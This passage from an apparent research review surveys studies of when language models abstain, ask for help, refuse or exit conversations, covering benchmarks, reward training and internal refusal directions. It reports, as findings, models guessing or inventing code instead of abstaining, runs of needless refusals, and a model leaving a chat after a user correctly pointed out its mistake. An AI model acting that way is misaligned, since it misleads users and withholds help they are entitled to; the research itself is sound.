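The scoring rule favors guessing. With 4 points for a correct answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, choosing an option pays off on average whenever its probability of being correct is above 0.2. A model that assigns a 30% chance to the nearest option being the intended answer should therefore choose it. Kim and Jung kept the 4-point reward, even though no answer could earn it, to avoid revealing that the correct option was missing. Some of the wrong choices may therefore be reasonable guesses on a badly written question.

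However, the models don't seem to have calculated this way. Under the third instruction, raising the penalty from half a point to 2 points raises the break-even probability from 0.11 to 0.33, yet no model's rate of wrong choices varied by more than 1.5 points.

The published replies suggest that models tend to assume the list must contain the correct answer. GPT-5-mini correctly computed the sum of a series as about 1.582, then chose 1.618 as the closest option. On another question, it got 3, noted that 3 wasn't on the list, and concluded that the examiner must have meant a related problem whose answer is 6. In both cases, it had been instructed to abstain if no choice was correct.

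### When a change of wording matters

Rephrasing an abstention instruction without changing when it applies seems to make little difference. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), models matched several reading questions to one shared list of answers, from which the researchers had deleted some correct ones. The researchers either told models to write "none" if a question's answer was not among the candidates, or told them that some questions might have no correct answer in the list and to answer "none" for those. Across five models, the rate of wrong answers to unanswerable questions differed by at most 2.8 points between the two wordings.

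That result is weaker than it looks, because the five models appear to be ones that answered 92% to almost 100% of the unanswerable questions anyway. The effects of different ways of suggesting "none" are hard to compare in models that almost never write it.

The option's placement can matter far more. Eltahir and colleagues also asked the questions one at a time, either printing "none of these" as an option or only permitting "none" in the instruction. Qwen3-8B wrongly answered 45.7% of the unanswerable questions when the option was printed and 97.5% when it was not. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 10.3% and 12.0%. An experiment comparing a printed "None of the above" with an instruction to say "I don't know" would therefore measure the effect of placement along with any effect of wording.

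| What changed | Same claim or condition? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" became "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" (Ling and colleagues) | Yes, given the instruction | No significant difference |
| One instruction to write "none" became another (Eltahir and colleagues) | Yes | At most 2.8 points |
| "None of the above" became "I don't know" as a stopping phrase (Xu and colleagues) | No | Exactly right sets fell by 1.1 to 2.2 points |
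| "If you are unsure" became "if none is correct" (Kim and Jung) | No | Wrong choices fell by 5.3 to 23.4 points |

Near-synonyms can be interchangeable, but phrases that make different claims, like the three medical wordings that Guo and colleagues compared, may not be. Whether two phrases are near-synonyms depends on the prompt. In the bladder question, "I don't know" describes the model and leaves open whether the list contains the right drug. In the logic puzzles, the instruction defined the third answer as "undetermined", so "I don't know" could take on that meaning. That it worked as well as "Unknown" in the puzzles is therefore no reason to expect it to work as well as "None of the above" in a medical exam.

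Equal rates in separate conditions also can't show that a model is indifferent between two phrases. For example, "Cerulean" drew nearly as many choices as "Unknown" when each was the only way to abstain, but if both were on the same list, a model would surely choose "Unknown" almost every time. The separate rates measure how often a model abstains with whatever option is available, not which option it would choose if there were two.

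A model can also decline the same number of puzzles under two wordings but decline different puzzles. The significance test that Ling and colleagues used wouldn't detect this, because it only compares how many puzzles switched in each direction. They published the rates for each wording, but not how much the abstentions overlapped.

Putting both phrases on one list would settle whether a model is indifferent between them, but none of these four studies did so for two ways of abstaining. The list should also appear both with and without the correct answer, as in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which tests scientific knowledge about the Arctic. Each question has two versions, one with the correct answer and one with an extra distractor in its place. Both versions include "I abstain from answering" among five options in random order. Replacing that option with both "None of the listed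 answers is right" and "I don't know" would show which one a model picks in each version.

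## Choosing between asking for help, declining and leaving

In the medical experiment, picking "I need assistance" brought no help and ended the trial, just as picking "I don't know" did. But in ordinary use, a request for help continues the task, a refusal stops it, and an exit ends the whole conversation. A model that doesn't rank the phrases consistently might still rank these actions consistently, because the choice matters more.

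### Asking for a better picture

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which asking for help works. It gives 22 multimodal models, which take images as well as text, questions about pictures with missing information. In one picture, the model has to name an object completely hidden by red blocks. It can ask for the blocks to be moved left or right, answer "I cannot tell", or choose one of four objects: a screwdriver, a banana, a vase or a spatula. If the model asks for a move, it gets a new picture with the blocks shifted and chooses again. Seven moves in the same direction bring the object into full view. If the model answers "I cannot tell" or names the wrong object, the trial ends and counts as a failure.

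The six other scenarios work similarly. They include blurred photographs that the model can ask to have sharpened, sketches that start with a single stroke, and videos in which somebody walks in front of the camera. De Min and colleagues dropped every question that at least a quarter of the models could answer from the first picture, which left 7,557 of the 17,909 questions.

The models answered 79.8% of the questions correctly when they saw clear pictures, but only 17.5% when they had to ask for the missing information. The gap was widest for objects hidden behind blocks, where accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. GPT-5.2 almost never asked anyone to move the blocks and got none of those questions right. Its overall score of 24.8% came mostly from one scenario with cropped photographs, where it scored 93.6% while making almost no requests. De Min and colleagues suspect that such high scores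 come from photographs in the training data. Without that scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 13%.

Models that didn't ask either guessed or abstained. De Min and colleagues compared six models in detail and found that three abstained more often than they asked, and the other three did the reverse. Two of the six were versions of LLaVA-NeXT built on different language models, and one was in each group. In the two other families, the smaller model asked more.

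The researchers then replaced the useful requests with useless ones from other scenarios, such as "rewind the video" for a sketch. The three models that usually abstained made 60%, 86% and 90% fewer requests. The three that usually asked kept asking, and one of them, LLaVA-NeXT with the Vicuna language model, raised its rate from 37% to 49%. De Min and colleagues conclude that these three models were avoiding the abstention option rather than looking for information.

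A model that prefers asking to abstaining even when asking can't help has an order of preference, but a bad one. The three abstaining models did better here, since "I cannot tell" is the right choice when every request on the list is useless. But they often made the mistake of choosing it when a request would have worked.

Some of the apparent preference for asking may also come from the number of requests on the list. Two of the seven options for the red blocks are requests and only one is an abstention, so a model that chose at random would ask twice as often as it abstained. Requests make up between one in six and four in nine of the options, depending on the scenario, and a rate of 37% is within that range. The order of the options is less of a concern because the researchers shuffled the requests and the abstention together, though they always listed both before the possible answers.

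### Hints, habits and rewards

When given a hint in each scenario about what to ask for, such as "moving the occluding object might reveal what is behind it", models made 1.9 more requests per trial on average. Accuracy rose only from 17.5% to 25.8%, which De Min and colleagues say is no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases, the models kept asking until they reached the limit.

The OpenAI model o4-mini improved much more than the average. With hints, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 55.7%, with only 1.3 requests per trial. LLaVA-NeXT with the Mistral language model also followed the hint, increasing its requests from 0.3 to 2.1 per trial, but it did not make good use of the new pictures, and its accuracy rose only from 4.5% to 5.9%.

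Models that had already asked for help also tended to ask again, whether or not they still needed it. In the main test, each turn showed the model only the current picture. When the researchers included the earlier turns, requests rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per trial and accuracy fell by 7 points.

Removing the list changed which models asked most, so a researcher who used only lists would have misidentified the models most likely to ask. In free text, where a second model judged the replies, the open models made a valid request in 0.9% to 10.7% of cases. LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral, which mostly abstained when it had a list, had the second-highest rate, at 10.5%. InternVL3-1B, which had the best accuracy of the open models with a list, had a rate of only 3.9%. The rates can't be compared between formats, because the judge accepted requests that weren't on the original lists.

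De Min and colleagues also trained two models to ask for help, using reinforcement learning, which makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, a fixed amount $r$ for a valid request, and 0 for anything else, including abstaining and wrong answers. Because wrong answers were not penalized, the threshold rule for abstaining, applied to asking instead, implies that the model should answer only when its confidence is above $r$.

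Raising $r$ produced more requests, as expected. Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 0.4 requests per trial before training, 0.9 after training with $r = 0.5$, 1.2 with $r = 0.75$ and 15.1 with $r = 1$. Its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4% with $r = 0.5$ and 38.6% with $r = 0.75$. With $r = 1$, an answer can never earn more reward than a request, and the model mostly stopped answering. Its accuracy on video tutorials fell to 5.4%.

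The other model, LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral, didn't collapse in this way. With $r = 1$ it made 3.7 requests per trial and reached 40.7%, so the rule describes the incentive but doesn't predict exactly what a model will learn. The training used only sketches and cropped photographs, but the skill carried over to other scenarios. With $r = 0.75$, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 12.4% to 55.6% on the tutorials.

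A developer can shift the balance between asking and answering by changing one number. The reward always favoured asking over abstaining, however, because it made abstaining worthless. That suits a test in which help is always available, but it gives a model no reason to learn to say "I cannot tell" when nobody can help. Offering the trained models the useless requests would show whether they had learned when asking is useful or only that asking is rewarded.

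### A run of refusals in one session

Models also fail to ask about faulty questions in plain text. Gupta (2026), in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, wrote 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. Four models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, replied to each prompt under two system prompts, giving 3,200 responses. The models' rates of over-compliance, which means giving a substantive reply when the prompt calls for clarification, refusal or deferral, ranged from 58.0% to 98.8%. An instruction to seek clarification reduced the rate only in GPT-4.1-mini.

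Newer models still make up code when a programming request is impossible. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 17 models received 270 coding requests that no program could satisfy. They made up code in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. In the other 15%, they found a legitimate way to respond, such as correcting a misspelled name. They refused almost only when a request was impossible, with one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses to solvable requests.

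Gupta used fixed rules to sort the responses into nine categories. These separated terminal refusals, which close the matter, from clarifying refusals, which ask the user for something and so count as help-seeking. On ambiguous prompts, only Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a long run of terminal refusals, which made it look as if the model firmly preferred refusing to asking in these cases.

The run of refusals was an artefact of sending the prompts to the model one after another in a single session. When Gupta gave every prompt its own session and repeated the test three times, over-compliance remained common, but the run of refusals was not a stable property of the model.

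A language model's next response depends on all the text in the session, including its own earlier responses, so one refusal can make the next more likely. A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model refuses 5% of ambiguous prompts in a fresh session or after it has answered the previous prompt, but 95% after it has refused the previous one. In a long session, the share of refusals $s$ settles where

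$$s = 0.05(1-s) + 0.95s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s = 0.5$$

The model refuses half the prompts in one long session, compared with 5% in separate sessions. The refusals come in runs of 20 on average, so there are only two or three runs in 100 prompts. Treating the 100 responses as independent choices would greatly exaggerate the evidence for a preference.

Repeated choices within a single session are therefore poor evidence of a stable preference order, because the first refusal may have been nearly random and led to the rest. In ProactiveBench, the same dependence on earlier turns produced repeated requests for help. A model could appear to prefer refusing in one session and asking for help in another, depending on its first response.

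A run of refusals still matters to users, who often ask many questions in one conversation. After one ambiguous question triggers a refusal, the model might also refuse several later questions that it would have answered in new conversations. Researchers who want to predict what users see should also test long conversations and report those results separately.

### Three ways to leave

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to leave a conversation, which they call bailing. They were interested in whether models have preferences that matter morally, but their data also bear on whether models choose consistently. They compared three methods:

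1. A tool: the model can call a software function if it would prefer to switch to a new interaction.
2. A string: the model can write a code word at any time for the same purpose.
3. A prompt: after the model's response, a temporary message asks whether it wants to continue or leave, and the model replies with one of two emojis.

All three methods came with a statement that the choice wouldn't affect the current conversation, so the exits were closer to stated wishes than to real departures. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes acted as if it had missed this statement, calling the tool up to 15 times before doing what the user had asked.

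Ensign and colleagues tested three open models on real conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and its underlying models. The tested model took over at each user message, and a conversation counted as an exit if the model chose to leave at any point. Exit rates ranged from 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the set of conversations. If a conversation has ten user messages and the chance of leaving is the same at each one, a 32% exit rate corresponds to about 4% per message.

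The higher figures are probably too high because the models were continuing text that other models had written. In a separate check, putting responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 into the conversation raised exit rates, which suggests that the original figures could be up to four times too high. GPT-4 often gave the same one-line refusal, which may have encouraged exits, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's varied responses had a similar effect. Ensign and colleagues have no good explanation for this effect.

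The other reason is that the models sometimes misread the question. Of the 8,319 conversations that Qwen2.5-7B apparently chose to leave under the prompt method, 1,852 (22%) were false exits. For instance, if a user had asked for a translation, the model could translate the message about leaving instead of answering it. After both corrections, the estimated range is 0.06% to 7%.

To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single prompts in 163 categories, based on situations where models leave. Most are harmful requests, but others involve disgusting topics, emotional intensity or the model's supposed feelings. The researchers ran each prompt ten times with each method. The median exit rate was only 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models.

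### Order and wording of the exit

With the prompt method, the order of the options affected how often models left. The effect was largest for Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that left conversations of every kind. On 59 neutral prompts, it left 59% of the time when leaving was the first option and 11% of the time when continuing was first.

The position bias didn't always have the same direction, even within one model. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured one position on some of the BailBench prompts and the other position on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B's bias reversed when the researchers removed the words about feeling disrespected, upset or uncomfortable and asked only whether it would prefer to switch. Researchers therefore need to test every prompt and wording with the options in both orders, because they can't measure position bias on one set of prompts and subtract it from the results on another.

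Changing the description of the exit had mixed effects. Ensign and colleagues originally used "switch to a new interaction" because they worried that "end the conversation" sounded too drastic. When they tried "end this chat" instead, some combinations of model and method produced more exits.

Rewording mostly changed how often models left, while the kinds of situation they left stayed much the same. Switching between the tool, the string and the prompt also changed which prompts led to an exit. Moving the question about leaving into the system prompt changed the pattern again.

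A model's order of preferences can stay the same when it leaves more often overall, but can reverse when different prompts lead it to leave. Suppose a model leaves 8% of conversations about disgusting topics and 2% of those in which a user corrects it. If a new wording doubles both rates, the model is still more inclined to leave the disgusting topics. If the rates are 8% and 2% when it leaves with the tool, but 2% and 8% when it leaves with the string, the two methods imply opposite orders. Ensign and colleagues found that different prompts led to exits and couldn't explain why, but they don't consider this sensitivity a reason to dismiss the preferences.

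A failed control experiment suggests that models may sometimes use an exit tool because it is the only available alternative to answering, rather than because they prefer to end the conversation. To check whether the mere presence of a tool changes a model's behavior, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only generates a random word. The model started using it to avoid answering uncomfortable requests, much as models in the logic puzzles chose "Cerulean" to mean "undetermined".

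### How exits relate to refusals

Models sometimes leave a conversation without refusing, which suggests that leaving is not just a stronger form of refusing. Ensign and colleagues found that this happened in 0% to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method. On BailBench, the figure was below 2% for most models.

Some of these figures rest on an approximation. A model that calls the exit tool may write nothing else, so nobody can tell whether it would have refused. For the tool and the string, the researchers therefore measured refusals in separate runs with no exit available, then multiplied two probabilities for each prompt:

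$$P(\text{exit without refusal}) \approx P(\text{exit}) \times P(\text{no refusal})$$

This formula treats exits and refusals of the same prompt as independent. Suppose a model refuses a prompt in half its runs and would leave in exactly those runs. Its true rate of leaving without refusing is zero, but the formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 25%. The approximation is accurate when a model always responds to a prompt the same way, but it can exaggerate the difference between exits and refusals when the model's responses vary.

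Some exits have nothing to do with refusing a harmful request. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. When asked why, it wrote that leaving would keep the user from relying on more wrong information. Models' accounts of their own behavior can be unreliable, and admitting the mistake would have served the user better.

Models also sometimes refuse a request without leaving the conversation. The researchers got this behavior most reliably with requests that involved immediate danger to others, such as a request for help hiding evidence after planting a bomb. They suggest that the model stays because it might talk the user out of causing harm.

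Across models, the refusal rate on BailBench didn't appear to predict the exit rate. The statistical tests were inconclusive, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

### Comparing the three actions

Refusal rates and exit rates don't show whether a model prefers refusing or leaving, because it can do both in the same conversation. With the prompt method, the model responds to the user first and then decides whether to leave. If it refuses 60% of harmful requests and leaves 2% of the conversations, it may prefer refusing to leaving, or it may refuse first and then see no reason to leave.

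Over-compliance rates show that models usually answer even when they should ask for help or decline. These rates are weak evidence of a preference, though, because a model may answer an ambiguous question without noticing the ambiguity, in which case it never chose between asking and refusing.

ProactiveBench comes closest to a direct comparison, since asking and abstaining are options on the same list and a model can pick only one. Some models asked more than they abstained and others did the reverse, which is evidence against a preference order shared by all models. Each model may still have its own order. Testing that would require a single model's choices on each type of picture, from lists with equal numbers of requests and abstentions.

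Developers sometimes prescribe the order in which a model should try these options. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 had a working tool for ending conversations, with instructions to use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning, and never where there was a risk of suicide or violence. Microsoft's earlier Bing chatbot appears to have had nearly the opposite rule. According to instructions that a user published, it had to stop responding and end the conversation whenever it was in a confrontation with the user. So if Claude consistently redirected first and left last, that would show that it follows its instructions, but would be little evidence of what it would choose without them.

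None of these experiments made a model choose among asking for help, declining and leaving. A direct test could follow the design for the four phrases, comparing every pair of actions in kinds of situation fixed in advance. Researchers would also have to carry out the action the model picked and start a new session for every trial. The situations should include one in which leaving is sensible, such as a user who sends only insults.

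## What accounts for the inconsistency

When researchers changed the options, the instructions or the session, models changed how they declined, and often whether they declined. Five explanations could account for this. Several may be true together, but each leads to a prediction that can be tested.

### Training that rewards answers and particular phrases

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning on questions that a program can mark. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining, however the model words the abstention.

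*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) changes this reward. Its method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Under the threshold rule, with $c = \lambda$ and $a = 0$, the model should answer only when its confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

The study trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on MedMCQA questions with "I don't know" as option E, using a different penalty for each copy. It then tested the copies on new MedMCQA questions and on MedQA, which was not in the training data. The abstention rates below are 100% minus the published share of questions answered.

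| Penalty $\lambda$ | Confidence needed | MedMCQA: abstained | MedMCQA: accuracy when answering | MedQA: abstained | MedQA: accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0% | 50.1% | 0.0% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 46.2% | 59.3% | 24.4% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 78.9% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 92.8% | 87.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on almost every question. With a penalty of 1, it tended to abstain on harder questions. The copy with no penalty got 37.6% right on the MedMCQA questions that the copy with a penalty of 1 mostly declined, compared with 50.1% overall.

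Before the penalty training, stating a larger penalty in the prompt had little effect on how often the model chose "I don't know". Raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the rate from 6.6% to 5.9%. In this model, at least, the training reward determined that rate.

The reward also applied to only one phrase. A reply that the marking program couldn't read lost $1.5\lambda$ points. With the penalty $\lambda$ set to 5, a model that wrote "I need assistance" instead of choosing E would presumably have lost 7.5 points, more than the 5 points for picking a wrong drug. If a developer rewards "I don't know" in one set of exercises and a stock refusal in another, the model may learn two separate habits without ranking one above the other. Some models use fixed sentences for most of their bare refusals, which fits this account.

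Mohamadi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for abstaining. They had trained the same small model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In 44 abstentions, 59% of the stated reasons concerned time or effort ("This is taking too long"), 23% difficulty, 14% a dead end in the reasoning and 5% the number of cases to check. Models trained with a penalty of 1 or 2 mostly cited effort, while those trained with a penalty of 10 more often cited difficulty.

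The reward was the same for every reason, so if the shift is real, the model changed its stated reason for abstaining without being trained to. But the researchers don't give counts for each penalty, and 44 replies spread over several penalties leave few for each. The prompt may also have supplied the reasons, since it told the model to write "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, if the puzzle seemed too complex or contradictory, or if it couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens. The reasons were also similar whether or not a model with a lower penalty could often solve the puzzle, so they helped a reader little in judging whether the abstention was justified.

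Training better explains why models rarely abstain than why their choice of phrase varies. Familiarity with a phrase can't fully explain that choice, since models chose random words such as "Cerulean" nearly as often as "Unknown" when the instructions gave those words a meaning.

This could be tested directly by training three copies of a model with the same questions and penalties, changing only the phrase that earns 0 points: "None of the listed answers is right", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". If each copy came to prefer the phrase that earned 0 points in its training when all three phrases were listed, that would show that training could produce the order of preference. If all three copies kept the model's original order, this explanation would be wrong.

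### Confusing the reasons for declining

A model might have a sensible order of preference for each kind of situation and still look erratic because it can't reliably distinguish the situations. Choosing between "None of the above" and "I don't know", for example, requires a signal that separates faulty questions from gaps in the model's knowledge.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, looked for such a signal in five models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from SelfAware, which includes some questions with no definite answer, and fell into three groups: answerable questions that the model got right, answerable ones that it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

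Wagner compared the model's confidence, based on the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity just before it answers. Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a random question from one group above a random question from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Separating right from wrong answers | Separating answerable from unanswerable questions |
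|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Confidence was about equally low whether the model had answered wrongly or the question had no answer. A model that relied on confidence alone could abstain in both cases, but could not distinguish an unanswerable question from a gap in its own knowledge.

Much of the probe's near-perfect performance may come from vocabulary, so its scores may not show that the missing information is inside the network. A classifier given only the words of the question, without any language model, scored 0.87, because the unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects than the answerable ones.

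Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false assumption. The word-based classifier fell to 0.59 and the probe to between 0.69 and 0.73. Classifiers trained on the models' confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58. When asked directly whether a question contained a false assumption, four models scored 0.64 to 0.67, but the fifth scored 0.43, worse than chance. The models' internal states therefore contain some information about the false assumption that doesn't fully reach their replies.

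When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it objected to 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that didn't. One of its objections, that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", was itself false. Without the instruction, it didn't explicitly object to any question. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones, so the instruction made it object more often but didn't help it tell flawed questions from sound ones.

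Llama's objections were more often justified when the probe determined which questions came with the instruction. Llama then objected to 42% of the flawed questions and 14% of the sound ones. With equal numbers of flawed and sound questions, the share of justified objections therefore rose from 56% to 75%, which is less than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes.

The same confusion could make the order of the medical phrases unstable. A prompt that draws attention to faulty lists would raise the rate of "None of the above" on every question, including those where "I don't know" is the right reply. A prompt about uncertainty would instead raise the rate of "I don't know" on every question. The researcher would see the order reverse only because the two prompts encouraged different phrases.

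The confusion can't be complete, because in Kim and Jung's mathematics experiment, models could apparently tell a list with no correct option from their own uncertainty when they had worked out an answer and only had to look for it on the list. An unanswerable question in SelfAware also differs from an exam question with its answer deleted, and larger models may be better at identifying what is wrong with a question.

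A researcher could test this explanation by offering both "None of the above" and "I don't know" as options on two kinds of question, some with the right answer deleted and some about obscure facts with the right answer present. If a model confuses the reasons for declining, it should choose the two phrases in the same proportions for both kinds. If it mostly chose "None of the above" for the first kind and "I don't know" for the second, but its order of preference still changed with the wording of the prompt, confusion about the reasons couldn't be responsible.

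### One decision to decline, several grounds

Models may be fairly consistent about whether to decline and vary only in how they do it. That could happen if the network produces the decision and the stated reason for it separately.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared abstentions for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety or privacy reasons. They wrote 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In a group about phone numbers, for example, one prompt might ask for an invented person's number and another for a private individual's. The other two would be similar requests that a model should answer.

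The researchers examined three models and a further-trained version of each. For each kind of declining, they averaged the difference in internal activity between prompts the model should decline and their answerable counterparts, which gives a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

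At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common one. This follows from the first result, so it is not additional evidence. If two directions have similarity $s$, each has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$ with the direction halfway between them, which is 0.92 when $s = 0.70$.

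The two kinds of declining, over knowledge and over safety, separated mainly in the last layers. When Son and colleagues used the logit lens to translate the final directions into words, the part the directions shared favored generic tokens such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between them favored "presently" on the knowledge side and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. They call this process "commit-then-specify" because the network first commits to declining and then specifies the reason.

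If that is right, a small change to the prompt might affect the reason a model gives for declining but not whether it declines. For example, a model could decline the same question every time but write "I don't know" on one occasion and "I can't help with that" on another.

The claim about the sequence is less well supported than the claim about the shared part. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on abstentions for lack of knowledge, but one trained on those abstentions was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. This asymmetry was present from the early layers, so the network represents the two kinds of prompt differently long before the final layers. The measure of late separation also depends on the size of the internal activity, which usually grows from layer to layer, so some of the late increase may reflect that growth.

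The choice of prompts also limits the findings. Son and colleagues kept only the groups of prompts in which all six models declined and answered as intended, which makes the comparison cleaner but removes the borderline cases where inconsistency is most likely.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, used a wider range of prompts and found more variety in refusal directions. Their 11 sets of prompts included hate speech, requests for professional advice, tasks beyond a model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two sets typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated. Refusals about safety and content formed one cluster, and responses to impossible or incomplete requests formed another.

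These similarities are lower than those between the matched prompts, perhaps partly because the 11 sets differ in topic and style. Even so, when Joad and colleagues broke the internal activity into smaller features, they found a few that were active across the different kinds of declining. Many others were active in only one or a few kinds. Some of these specialised features appeared with terse "I don't understand" replies and others with legal disclaimers.

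Both studies therefore support a common component and more specific ones. Neither compared two phrases used in the same situation, such as "I don't know" and "I need assistance" when a child's weight is missing, so the link to wording is still an inference.

The medical experiment is hard to reconcile with a strict version of this account. If a model decided to decline before it chose a reason, the wording of the only option for declining shouldn't affect how often it chose that option. Yet models chose "I need assistance" less often than "I don't know", though neither was the correct answer. A defender of the account could reply that the model has no reason left to specify, because the input already contains the phrase and the model outputs only a letter.

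Free-text replies would better test whether models are consistent in deciding to decline but inconsistent in how they do it. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times in separate sessions. The results would support this explanation if the model declined 95 times and split those replies evenly between admitting ignorance and asking for help. The explanation would fail if the model declined in only half the sessions but always in the same form.

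### Confidence that responds poorly to costs

A model's confidence could affect whether it abstains, while the penalty for a mistake has little influence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* and the penalty experiments measure different parts of this decision, although their results appear to conflict.

The researchers behind *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* worked in four phases:

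1. GPT-4o answered 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options and no way to abstain. It got 63.7% right.
2. They added a fifth option for when it saw no clearly correct answer, and warned it that "It's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o chose this option 56.6% of the time, although every question had a correct answer on the list.
3. They directly strengthened or weakened the internal signal of confidence in another model, Gemma 3 27B.
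4. They told models to answer only above a stated level of confidence, and otherwise to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

Confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The third phase showed that this was more than a correlation, as Gemma's abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the confidence signal at its weakest to 7.0% with it at its strongest.

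GPT-4o still didn't abstain very selectively. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have been right on about 337 of the 566 questions it declined, or 60%. The study also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results apply to models that abstained more often.

Mohamadi and colleagues instead varied the penalty for wrong answers. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Across these four conditions and a fifth that mentioned no penalty, the models gave about 70,000 responses to MedQA questions, and none was "I don't know".

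The models got between 6% and 36% of those questions wrong. At the highest penalty, even a model that got 6% wrong would average $0.94 - 100 \times 0.06 = -5.06$ points per question, while one that always abstained would score 0. The result was less extreme on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100.

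In other experiments, too, penalties for errors had little influence on whether models abstained. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, which uses a test called RiskEval, found that models almost never abstained even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best policy. Mohamadi and colleagues also cite *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), in which Wu and colleagues found that models answer too often when errors are heavily penalized.

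These results don't contradict the four-phase study, because the two experiments gave GPT-4o different questions and different rules to follow. It abstained on more than half the questions in one and on none of the MedQA questions in the other. A model given a threshold only has to compare its confidence with that number, whereas a model given a penalty of 100 points first has to work out that answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Models may well abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold that a stated penalty barely changes.

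As in the medical experiment, overconfidence could produce the same behavior. Mohamadi and colleagues didn't report the models' confidence for these questions, so their results can't show whether the models failed to consider costs or failed to notice their own uncertainty.

They do give an example that seems to settle the matter. DeepSeek-V3 faced a penalty of 5 on a problem about two people's salaries. It called the problem ambiguous and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", then answered $99,076.92, which the researchers marked wrong. However, that answer may be correct. Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his salary later rose by 40%. If hers rose by 40% too, their new total is

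$$1.4 \times \left(40{,}000 + \frac{40{,}000}{1.3}\right) \approx 99{,}076.92$$

The model did override its own warning, but the example may also show a faulty answer key.

If a penalty of 100 points doesn't change how often a model abstains, a small difference in value between "I don't know" and "I need assistance" is unlikely to change how often it uses each phrase. Differences in those rates would then come from something else, such as the instructions or each option's position in the list.

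Losing 4 points for a mistake is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 80%, so a model should behave identically whether the prompt states the penalty or says to answer only above 80% confidence. If it responded correctly to the threshold but not to the penalty, it would be failing to convert the penalty into a threshold. Repeating the test with each phrase for declining or asking for help would show whether this failure affects the model's order of preference among them. If a model responded correctly to penalties with every phrase and its order was still unstable, poor use of penalties couldn't explain the instability.

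### An order that changes with the context

The four-phase study also provides unplanned evidence about the effect of wording. The instructions that worked for GPT-4o in the last phase barely worked for Gemma 3 27B, which asked for advice less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time above that.

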